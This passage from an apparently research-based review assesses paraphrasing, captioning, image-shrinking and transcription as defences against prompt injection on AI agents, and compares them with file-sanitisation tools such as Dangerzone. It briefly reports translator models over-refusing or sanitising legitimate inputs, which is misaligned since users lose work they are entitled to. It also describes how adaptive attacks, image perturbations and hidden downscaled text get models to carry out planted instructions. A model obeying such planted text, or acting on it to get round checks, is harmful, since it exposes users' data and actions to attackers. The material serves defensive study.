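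The attacks in the first and last rows differed in more than the presence of a captioner, so the rows don't show that adding one tripled the risk. The attacker knew the captioner's parameters in one case and no parameters in the other. The white-box attack could make the captioner write long, emphatic orders that looked nothing like a caption, whereas the black-box attack mostly pushed the image towards a short false description, such as the wrong colour of chair. This difference in messages may also explain why implied obedience was higher in the second row, since a model has less reason to doubt a plausible description than a strange order. The 50% may be an overestimate, because the altered photo was also in the screenshot and could have influenced the agent directly.

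The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same model and attack method. The attack succeeded 19% of the time with captions and 10% without. This is probably because GPT-4o captioned each photo separately, so the altered photo took up the whole image, whereas in the screenshot it was small and surrounded by accurate information. In a simplified test, the black-box attack succeeded 13% of the time when the photo was small and the page described the real product, and 55% of the time when the photo was larger and the page had no such description.

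Captioning also removed much of the benefit of keeping the attacker from controlling any text. When Wu and colleagues let the attacker add a sentence to the product listing instead of altering the photo, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. An attacker who could only change pixels did almost as well when the system used the open captioner.

### Secret parameters and substitute models

For the black-box attack on GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues computed each perturbation on four versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images with text, and hoped it would also work on GPT-4o. In a test on GPT-4V, perturbations that worked on all four versions produced the intended caption 71% of the time, compared with 9% to 31% for those computed on a single version. Keeping a captioner's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection if the captioner resembles models that anyone can download.

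These results are for models from 2024. In the earlier tests of newer commercial models, perturbations computed on other models rarely worked, but the aim was to make the model call a tool, which is harder than getting a wrong colour into a caption. A defender might also choose a small open captioner to save money, and an attacker could then use its parameters directly.

### Checking one translation with another

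Wu and colleagues tried several defences against the white-box attack on the captioner. Telling the agent to trust the screenshot over the captions and to ignore planted instructions did not help. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text, including the captions, lowered attack success from 31% to 27.5%. That is a difference of seven tasks out of 200, which could be due to chance. The captioner had already turned the attack into a readable sentence before the paraphraser received it, so there was no fragile pattern left to break.

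A consistency check worked much better. GPT-4o also captioned each image, and its caption replaced the open model's if the two disagreed. This cut the attack's success almost to zero, because the attacker had altered the photo to fool the open model. The check was expensive, though, since 70% of the web pages had more than ten images.

The check also gives the attacker a new target. When the two captions disagree, the check keeps GPT-4o's, so an attacker who controls that caption no longer needs to fool the first captioner. The black-box attack had already put its message into 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so Wu and colleagues give 38% as an upper limit on its success against the check. They did not measure the actual rate, which would probably be lower because the agent would not follow every message.

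They found the same pattern with other components. An evaluator that reviewed the agent's work and could ask for a second attempt lowered attack success from 31% to 25% when it received accurate captions. When it read the corrupted captions as well, attack success rose to 36%, and the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and sometimes rejected correct ones. A component that helps choose the agent's next action lowered attack success to 26% with accurate captions and raised it to 38% with corrupted ones. Adding a model to a system is safer if the model doesn't read anything the attacker can change.

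The decoy defence in an earlier section had a similar weakness, since an image designed to influence the caption raised attack success there too.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

Many AI systems shrink large images before passing them to a model, which saves computation but discards detail. This step is also a translator, though it is so simple that developers may not think of it as one. In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks in which a user uploads a picture that looks ordinary, and shrinking it produces harmful written instructions.

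This is possible because each pixel in the small image depends on only some of the pixels in the large one, or much more on some than on others. Suppose a system shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16, or about 6% of the original. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small image, while the other 94% still show the harmless picture. Methods that blend neighbouring pixels make this harder, but an attacker who knows the method can allow for the blending.

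Here translation removes the harmless picture that hides the attack, whereas defenders usually hope it will remove detail the attack depends on. A user who inspects the original cannot see the attack, so a system that asks people to approve an image should show them the version the model will receive.

### Paraphrasing tested on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the best adaptive test of paraphrasing for agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 Flash, without the other safeguards in Google's products. In each test, a user mentioned their passport number in a conversation and later asked for a summary of a calendar invitation. The invitation contained an instruction to write the number into the calendar event, where the attacker could read it.

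The attack succeeded only if the model made the correct function call with the correct number. The researchers tested each attack on 500 conversations with different passport numbers, so one piece of text had to work in many situations. They used three automated methods to write it:

- **Actor-Critic** has one language model write attacks and another suggest improvements, guided by how probable the target model finds the desired function call.
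- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make the function call more probable.
- **TAP** also uses a language model to refine attacks, but sees only the target's responses and measures how close they are to the desired function call.

In the paraphrasing defence, a second model reworded the retrieved text. Another defence, spotlighting, inserted special tokens every eight characters and told the model not to trust instructions in text marked this way. Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so in practice it resembles retokenisation.

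The next table gives the success rate of the best attack found with each method. "Fixed" attacks were prepared on the undefended model, and "adapted" attacks were prepared with the defence in place.

| Method | No defence | Paraphrase, fixed | Paraphrase, adapted | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
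| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Among the fixed attacks, paraphrasing worked best against Beam Search, as expected for an attack that relies on random tokens. It worked worst against TAP's fluent instructions, and once TAP could adapt, paraphrasing gave almost no protection. TAP found its best attack on the paraphraser after 1,080 queries. An effective attack on the undefended model cost less than $10, and there is no sign that paraphrasing made TAP much more expensive.

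The other two methods did worse when they adapted to the paraphraser, which seems odd because an attacker with more information should do at least as well. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect similar to obfuscated gradients. Both methods repeatedly change the attack and keep each change that makes the desired function call more probable. With a paraphraser in between, a small change to the attack might produce quite a different paraphrase. The probability is then a poor measure of whether the change was useful, and the search has little to guide it.

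The fixed attacks show that better inputs existed. A real attacker could prepare attacks both ways and use whichever worked best, which would give success rates of 53.0%, 17.6% and 95.2%. For Beam Search, 17.6% is therefore a better estimate of the risk than the adapted rate of 4.8%, which reflects how poorly that search worked against the paraphraser. Testing with only one kind of attack would have made the defence look better than it is.

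Spotlighting shows the more usual pattern, in which adaptation helps the attacker. It looked better than paraphrasing against fixed Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks, but adapting those attacks raised their success rates by more than 50 percentage points. Across eight defences and three attack methods, adapted attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 cases.

The defence that held up best is a classifier that sees only the user's request and the agent's proposed response, not the attacker's text, and judges whether the response makes sense for that request. Adapted attacks succeeded against it at most 3.0% of the time. The task is easy here because someone who asks for a summary has no reason to want a calendar event changed. Shi and colleagues point out that the classifier could miss an attack closer to the request, such as one that sends work emails to the wrong address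 when the user has asked to forward them. An attacker might also reach the classifier indirectly, by getting the agent to include instructions in its response.

### Results from an earlier Gemini

Paraphrasing had looked much better in earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, which used only fixed attacks and an email task. On the Pro version, it cut the success rate of Actor-Critic from 98.2% to zero, Beam Search from 99.4% to 0.8% and TAP from 87.8% to 36.4%. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need to retest defences on each new model. The newer model may have been better at following a reworded instruction, but this is uncertain because the tasks also differed.

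The Gemini 1.5 tests showed no loss of quality on legitimate inputs. The researchers had the model summarise 1,000 spam emails with ten different prompts, and an automated judge scored the summaries. The average score rose slightly with paraphrasing, from 0.287 to 0.305 on Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 on Pro. Summaries leave out most details anyway, so this test could miss details lost in paraphrasing. Shi and colleagues expected paraphrasing to do more damage to complicated or detailed text, which their data may not have included. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the agent cannot start work on an email until the paraphraser has finished, whereas a separate classifier can run at the same time as the agent.

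They also translated TAP's attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation made 74% of the attacks less successful, especially the strongest, but it improved some of the weaker ones. The strongest attacks presumably depended partly on their exact English wording, which the search had selected. An attacker who expected the translation could instead select wording that works after it.

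### What a secret is worth

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, none of which was a translator. Spotlighting came closest, but the version they tested only marks the text. It let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks and more than 95% of attacks adapted to it.

Their general method should still work against a translator. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best inputs to write new ones. This requires only a way to submit inputs and judge the results, so the attacker can treat the translator and target as a single system. TAP got past Gemini's paraphraser in much the same way.

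MELON, one of the twelve defences, shows roughly how much secrecy helps. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The defence relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second request. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded without knowledge of the defence.

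The informed attack gave the model different instructions to follow when it was summarising. The same trick may work on translators, because an attacker can often guess that a hidden model is summarising or paraphrasing the input, and write one passage for that model and another for the agent. Some of the staged attacks on the firewall sanitiser similarly included a decoy for the sanitiser to remove.

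People can also find weaknesses with little information. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 participants had limited knowledge of the systems and limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

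### The case for making attacks more expensive

Jain and colleagues argue that requiring every defence to survive an attacker with full knowledge of the system is too strict. Companies keep parameters secret, and systems such as Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to this. Optimised suffixes also take a lot of computation to find, so a defence that multiplied the computation needed could deter many attackers. Someone with full access to an open model could train it to stop refusing and would not need a jailbreak.

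This last argument applies to jailbreaks but not to prompt injection. An outside attacker may know every parameter of the open model behind a company's email assistant but be unable to retrain the company's copy. The attacker can still use those parameters to prepare a malicious email.

Athalye and colleagues, by contrast, do not consider a defence more secure than an equally robust one just because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Both are right about what counts as robust, but a defender may still care how much an attack costs. An attack worth trying on anyone at $10 is worth trying on only a few targets at $100,000. The adaptive TAP results suggest that a single paraphraser does not raise the cost nearly that much.

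Randomness has a similar limitation. A paraphraser that words its output differently each time makes any single attempt less reliable, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about 90% in 45. Randomness is more useful when the defender notices failed attempts and may block the attacker before one succeeds.

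Using several translators helps most if they have different weaknesses. In the experiments on web agents, GPT-4o was a good check on the open captioner because the same perturbation did not fool both. But Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. For example, if one captioner passes on the attacker's message 92% of the time and another 38%, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree would let the message through about 35% of the time. Using the second captioner alone would protect nearly as well.

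Variety and careful design did hold up in the PDA defence against altered images and in WaveGuard's speech-based transformations. In both cases, the attacker had to keep the changes small or hard to notice. Jain and colleagues note that text attacks on language models lack this constraint, because people generally do not check the inputs and the attacker can write almost as much text as the model accepts. A paraphraser that forces an attacker to write a longer or stranger email may therefore add little protection unless someone reads the email before it reaches the assistant.

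## What translation costs on legitimate inputs

Most of the text, images and recordings that a system translates are harmless, so the defence burdens its users whether or not anyone attacks. Translation takes extra time and money, and it can drop or change information that the task needs.

| What the translator loses or changes | Where it happens | Tasks that suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, such as amounts, code, identifiers and quotations | Paraphrases and summaries | Accounting, programming, legal work |
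| Worked examples inside a prompt | Paraphrases | Tasks where the model has to imitate the examples |
| How certain the author was | Paraphrases and summaries | Medicine, science |
| Layout, position and small details | Captions | Reading forms, using software, guiding robots |
| Tone and stress | Transcripts | Recognising sarcasm or distress |
| Violent or offensive detail | Paraphrases and summaries | Content moderation, criminal law |

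### Amounts, identifiers and certainty

A paraphraser that isn't given the task can remove details the task requires. Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, had a model paraphrase real company filings, regulations, research abstracts and reports on software failures before an agent read them. The agent completed 91.8% of its 122 tasks with the original documents and 82.8% with the paraphrases. One filing gave a division's sales as $380.1 million, up $116.9 million on the previous year, and divided the increase between organic growth and acquisitions. The paraphrase mentioned only substantial growth from both sources, so the agent could not have calculated anything from it.

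Paraphrasing gave almost no protection in return. The planted instructions imitated the documents' professional language, and their success rate fell only from 25.4% to 24.6%. Marking the retrieved text with delimiters, without changing its words, lowered the rate to 18.9% and left utility at 92.6%. The study is small, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Pai's own system first lists a document's facts, then requires the rewriter to keep every one and checks the result. This recovered nearly half of the lost utility, bringing utility to 86.9%. But if an attacker words an instruction as a fact, the system will require the rewriter to keep that too. Pai notes this weakness but did not test it.

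Models also make mistakes when copying data. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined a deployed agent that puts flight data into tables. In 25 of 943 answers (under 3%), the agent corrupted an identifier in an otherwise genuine set of rows, mostly when the tables were large. But these errors are hard to notice because a wrong flight number still looks valid, and a check that counts rows would miss them.

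Paraphrasing can also make a claim sound more certain than its author intended. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. As rated by a judge model, the degree of certainty changed in 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific paraphrases and 24.3% to 38.3% of the medical ones. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

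Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve certainty lowered the average for scientific sentences only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Human annotators often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so many of these changes are probably slight. Still, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning of essays further than human revisers did, even when told to make minimal edits.

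### Answering or refusing instead of rewording

Jain and colleagues found that their paraphraser sometimes answered a prompt instead of rewording it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They told models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle texts that were themselves questions or requests, with 100 examples of each combination of task and text type. The table gives the share of texts that two models rewrote correctly, according to a judge model.

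| Text to rewrite | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Request for code | 43% | 85% |
| Maths problem | 43% | 81% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning question | 5% | 22% |
| Multiple-choice question about social bias | 1% | 15% |
| Long passage followed by a question | 0% | 0% |

In some of the multiple-choice failures, the paraphraser may have left out the answer options, which would leave the target model unable to choose among them. Paraphrasing can also damage worked examples. If a prompt shows the model five reviews with their labels, the paraphraser may merge the reviews or reword the labels, leaving the target model with no format to imitate.

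These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make this error less often. But a passage followed by a question is one of the most common kinds of prompt, so a defender should test any paraphraser for this error before using it.

The model that does the translating can also refuse legitimate inputs. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini occasionally refused to paraphrase very offensive sentences, although the researchers needed the paraphrases to study offensive language. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts it as an error when a model refuses to translate a dangerous question into French or judge its sentiment, since neither task requires answering the question.

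*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) distinguishes refusals from "sanitized" output, in which the model does the task but deliberately softens or omits explicit details. Sanitized output is harder to notice than a refusal. A court summary that replaces an assault with a vague euphemism may read well, and nobody who sees only the summary can tell what is missing.

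### Repeated rewriting

A system may rewrite the same text several times, and each rewrite can add errors to those from earlier ones. For example, a paraphraser might reword an email, and an agent might then summarise it in its notes and later condense the notes.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used two small open models to translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news report originally described a lorry driver being fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the report described a bus being fined $50,000. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for an accident and an explosion.

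News articles lost factual accuracy roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. In tests by Yung and colleagues, the languages that protected best against attacks were outside the Indo-European family, which includes French but not Thai. The languages that damage attacks most may therefore also damage legitimate text most. Factual accuracy also fell steadily when Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase English text without translating it.

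Stronger models do much better but still accumulate errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model had to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is an error. The table gives the average share of content preserved.

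| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Reorganising a ledger is harder than paraphrasing an email, so these figures probably overstate how much a paraphraser would lose. Progress has also been fast, since only 16 months separate the two GPT models.

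About 80% of the loss came from occasional failures in which a document lost ten points or more in a single round trip. Such a failure occurred in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. A defender who tests a translator should therefore check its worst outputs as well as its average score.

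Longer documents also suffered more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those of about 10,000.

Studies disagree about whether reducing randomness helps. Mohamed and colleagues found that a temperature near zero almost stopped the loss of facts after the first two rounds. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable token increased changes in certainty. They also found that the effect grew with repetition in medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences sound more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

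A summary with a length limit can lose a fact because of its position in the text, regardless of its importance. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed an agent's summary of what it knew about a user. As the summary grew, a line about the user's favourite skincare brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The system then began cutting text from the end to stay within the limit, and the line disappeared.

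### Captions and transcripts

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much captions leave out, using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Each model described the images without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answered the questions from the captions, and could say that a caption did not contain the answer. The captioning models also answered the questions from the images. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from image to caption.

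| Model | Photographs | Documents | Product pages | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 answered almost 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so nearly all the information needed was visible to it. Part of the drop may come from Qwen2.5-72B's mistakes in reading the captions, but that can't explain the differences between captioners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored within 1.1 points of each other when they answered from the images, but Qwen2.5-72B's scores differed by 17.2 points when it answered from their captions. A defender therefore can't choose a captioner by how well it answers questions about images.

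Longer captions help up to a point. Claude scored 53.8% when it wrote very short captions, 79.0% when it described each image in detail, and 81.0% when it wrote as much as possible. Across all the models, these captions averaged 21, 317 and 471 words. A 300-word caption preserves much more of the image than a 20-word one, but it also has room to reproduce any instruction written in the image.

Translation easily loses small details, even ones that decide the answer. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 memories from an agent that contained enough information to answer a question, and replaced their images with captions. Only 60.8% were still sufficient with captions by GPT-4o mini, and 67.3% with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the captions didn't mention that some dates on a whiteboard were crossed out.

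Transcripts keep words but lose how they were said. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) compared audio models with a cascade, which works only from a transcript. The cascade did significantly worse only on questions that depend on stress or tone. *AzeroS* (2026) found that cascades did well on spoken questions about content but poorly where emotion, tone and style mattered.

The practical loss may be smaller than this suggests, because audio models don't always use the information they take in from audio. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that information about tone was present inside two such models but had little effect on their answers. If audio models got better at using such information, replacing audio with a transcript would reduce performance more.

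Errors can also make the output of later steps vaguer. *SAUCE* (2026) studied summaries of telephone conversations that software had transcribed and translated. When the text contained errors, the summariser often produced general statements that left out the details. These statements were accurate, so a check for false statements would not detect the loss.

### Unequal losses

A translator usually works best on the kind of language most common in its training data. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points,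 for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English.

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Many of the systems made almost no errors with standard American speech, so a developer who tests only on that accent could conclude that transcription does not degrade legitimate inputs.

Paraphrasers also shift text towards Standard American English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used a classifier to identify authors' language backgrounds from research abstracts. After models rewrote the abstracts, the classifier correctly identified as few as 11.3% of those by British authors and labelled more texts as American. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English.

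Text can keep its meaning when its dialect changes. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted questions from Standard American English into African American English and back, and 93.7% kept their meaning. But those questions started out in the standard dialect, so the result is weaker evidence about text by people who write in African American English. A system that grades writing or studies dialect would lose the evidence it needs even if every paraphrase were accurate.

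### Delay and expense

A rewriter generates roughly as much text as it reads, whereas a detector only outputs a label. This helps explain why the firewall sanitiser more than tripled the running time of an agent's tasks.

A system that searches a fixed collection can rewrite its documents in advance, so users face no extra delay. Pai estimates that the full process takes three to five model calls and costs about one cent per document, or $100 for 10,000 documents. But an agent can't do this for a web page or email it has never seen, and documents rewritten in advance can't be tailored to the user's question.

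### Translating only suspicious inputs

Gating limits the loss by leaving inputs unchanged unless a detector flags them. Let r be the detector's recall, the share of attacks that it flags. The remaining attack success rate is

A = r · A₁ + (1 − r) · A₀

where A₁ is the attack success rate with translation and A₀ is the rate without it. Similarly, if the detector wrongly flags a share f of legitimate inputs, benign utility is

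U = f · U₁ + (1 − f) · U₀

where U₁ is utility with translation and U₀ is utility without it.

In an invented example, attacks succeed 40% of the time without translation and 10% with it, and the system completes 90% of legitimate tasks without translation and 75% with it. The system translates only the inputs that the detector flags, which are 80% of attacks and 5% of legitimate inputs. Attacks then succeed 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% of the time, and the system completes 0.05 × 75% + 0.95 × 90% = 89.25% of legitimate tasks. The table applies these rates to 100 attacks and 10,000 legitimate tasks.

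| Invented example | No translation | Gated translation | Translation of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 9,000 | 8,925 | 7,500 |

With gating, false alarms cause 75 tasks to fail, whereas translating everything causes 1,500 to fail. Translating everything prevents six more attacks but causes 1,425 more failures, so it is worthwhile only if one successful attack does as much harm as about 240 failed tasks. That might be true of an assistant that can make bank transfers, but probably not of one that recommends films.

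Half of the 16 successful attacks got past the detector, so eight would still succeed even with a perfect translator. If attackers learned to write inputs that the detector flagged only 20% of the time, the attack success rate would rise to 34%, close to the rate with no defence. In the decoy-image experiment, the detector caught nearly all the requests written as programs but missed most of those written as logic problems.

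The formulas also assume that flagged inputs are otherwise typical. A detector may be more likely to miss fluent attacks, which translation wouldn't have stopped anyway, and may wrongly flag documents full of legitimate instructions, which translation damages most.

### Giving the translator the user's question

A translator that is given the question can keep the details needed to answer it, as when ECSO's captions included the positions of two elephants. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) gave models captions written for particular exam questions whose answer options were all images. Most models scored at least 10 percentage points higher than they did with no caption. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tailoring the captions to the questions.

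Giving captioners general hints does not replace giving them the actual questions. When Yang and colleagues gave them a list of subjects to cover, such as colours and table structure, GPT-5's score fell to 83.2%, from 90.3% with a simple request for detail. On documents, it fell from 90.8% to 72.4%. In one example, GPT-5 filled in the list like a form and wrote much less about each subject.

A translator that is given the question may also answer it instead of describing the input. Attackers can disguise instructions as relevant to the question, as they did with the firewall sanitiser.

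### Keeping the original

The most complete remedy is to give the target model the original input together with the translation. The model can then use details that translation can lose, such as an exact amount, a small part of an image or a tone of voice. But the attacker's exact words, pixels or sounds also reach the model, so translation no longer removes anything. In one of the ECSO tests, LLaVA gave harmless answers less often with both the image and the caption than with the caption alone.

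A system could give the model the original input only when the model marks the translation as inadequate. An attacker might then make an input that translates badly, such as a photograph too cluttered to caption, so that the model receives the original. Showing the original to the user instead is safer. The user can, for example, check an amount before approving a payment without exposing the model to the attacker's text.

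## Content disarm and reconstruction in computer security

Security engineers use a similar defence against malware in files. Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) treats every incoming file as suspect, without trying to decide whether it is malicious. It extracts the content that its rules permit and writes that content into a new file, and the recipient opens only the new file. In the notation M(T(x)), x is the incoming file, T is the CDR tool and M is the program that opens the new file.

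### Why scanning misses new malware

Some malicious files contain active content, such as a macro, which is a small program stored inside a document. Many ordinary file formats allow active content. New Zealand's government communications security agency, the GCSB, requires other agencies to block all of it from systems classified Confidential or higher. Other malicious files contain malformed data that triggers a bug in the program that opens them, letting the attacker take control.

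A scanner looks for patterns that match known malware, so it can miss malware that nobody has analysed yet. Attackers can also test a file on commercial scanners and change it until it passes, much as they adapt a prompt to evade a detector.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) measured this problem for one type of attack. A polyglot file is valid in two formats at once, so it can open as a photograph in one program and run as a script in another. The researchers tested pattern-matching rules that look for material foreign to image files. The rules caught 82.08% of image polyglots and had an F1 score of 90.15%. The F1 score combines the share of polyglots caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so the two figures imply that almost every alarm was correct. But the rules still missed nearly one polyglot in five, which the researchers considered too many unless speed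 was the main concern.

They therefore built a CDR tool called ImSan. It uses Pillow, a common software library for images, to read the picture and save it as a new file. The new file has nothing before or after the image data and nothing in the comment areas. Image polyglots hide their second file in these places, so ImSan removes it without having to find it. The tool works on 21 image formats.

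### Parsing, selecting and rebuilding

A CDR tool processes a file in three steps:

1. **Parse.** The tool reads the file according to the format's specification and separates it into parts, such as paragraphs, images and macros. If the file doesn't follow the specification, the tool can reject it.
2. **Select.** The tool keeps only the types of content on a list of permitted elements. It drops anything unfamiliar by default, whereas a scanner lets unfamiliar material through by default.
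3. **Rebuild.** The tool writes a new file from the permitted parts and works out the internal structure again from scratch.

The third step protects against malformed data. Suppose a document lists an image as 100 bytes long, but it takes up 5,000 bytes. A program that doesn't check this might set aside 100 bytes of memory and let the rest of the image overwrite something important. The CDR tool measures the image itself and writes the correct length in the new file.

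Files can also contain other files, such as a letter with a spreadsheet inside it, so the tool has to repeat the process for each one. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), by the security company Everfox, describes a product that removes any embedded item it can't process and tells the user it has done so.

CDR tools differ in how much of the original they keep.

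| Approach | What the tool does | What the user loses | What can still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing active content | Deletes macros and scripts but leaves the rest of the file alone | Automation | Malformed data in the rest of the file |
| Rebuilding in the same format | Writes a new file of the same type from permitted parts | Automation and unusual features | Valid content that triggers a bug in the program that opens it |
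| Flattening to a simpler format | Turns the document into something like a picture of each page | Editing, formulas and links | Mainly what the page visibly says |

The best choice depends on the task. A flattened budget spreadsheet still shows the totals, which is enough for someone who has to approve it but not for an accountant who needs to change the formulas.

### Dangerzone

Dangerzone is a free program that flattens documents. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US non-profit, maintains it for journalists and others who have to open files from strangers. The foundation reports in *Making electronic documents safer to work with* that Dangerzone's creator, Micah Lee, compares the process to printing a document and scanning it back in.

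Dangerzone passes the file to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access. Software in the sandbox converts the file to a PDF, unless it already is one, and then turns each page into a list of red, green and blue values for its pixels. Dangerzone builds a new PDF from these values, which can't contain macros, hidden tracking code or metadata (such as the author's name).

Pixel data is also easy to check. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has 1,240 × 1,754 pixels, which take up exactly 6,524,880 bytes at three bytes per pixel. A program only has to check the length, because every sequence of bytes of that length is a valid picture. To read the original document, a program might have to interpret fonts, compressed data, embedded files and scripts, any of which could trigger a bug.

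The dangerous stage is turning the document into pixels, because the software that does this has to open the attacker's file. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that Dangerzone's design assumes a determined attacker will find a flaw in this software and take control of it. The paper mentions a recent critical vulnerability in LibreOffice, the free office suite Dangerzone uses to open many documents.

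An attacker who controls the converter still has to get out of the sandbox. The obvious way out is through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can access the user's other files. Programs send the kernel requests, such as to open a file, and a bug in how it handles one could let the attacker escape. Earlier versions of Dangerzone ran the converter in a container whose filter blocked some requests, mostly obscure ones, but let the rest go directly to the Linux kernel.

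In 2024, Dangerzone 0.7.0 added gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google. The converter now sends its requests to gVisor, which handles most of them itself and can make only a narrow range of requests to the real kernel. gVisor is written in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors found in the Linux kernel. Dangerzone's developers also put gVisor inside a second container, and neither container has network access. Métaireau and colleagues consider virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, the gold standard of isolation, but Dangerzone's developers had found them too hard to maintain across operating systems.

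Independent reviewers found no critical vulnerabilities in Dangerzone, according to the foundation's *Reproducing the reproducible images*. This is good evidence that the developers built the program carefully, but it doesn't measure how often a malicious document would get through.

Isolation also can't guarantee that the new document is accurate. An attacker who took over the converter could make it return valid pixel data showing a different document. This matters little if the attacker wrote the original, since they could have put anything in it, but it matters more if the converter then processes other people's documents. A converter should therefore start afresh for each file.

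### Checking the output in a separate component

Governments and armed forces have a similar problem when they move data between networks they trust to different degrees. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gives as examples sending fixed-format messages between government and military systems and bringing business files into isolated systems. Engineers call the equipment for such transfers a cross-domain solution.

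The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed a pattern for importing data safely that divides the work among separate components. In Everfox's version, a file passes through four stages:

1. **Transformation.** Software on the untrusted side extracts the file's content and puts it into a much simpler data structure.
2. **One-way transfer.** Hardware sends the simple data towards the trusted side and allows nothing to return along the same path.
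3. **Verification.** A separate component checks that the data has the correct structure and drops anything invalid.
4. **Rebuilding.** Software on the trusted side writes a new file from the verified data.

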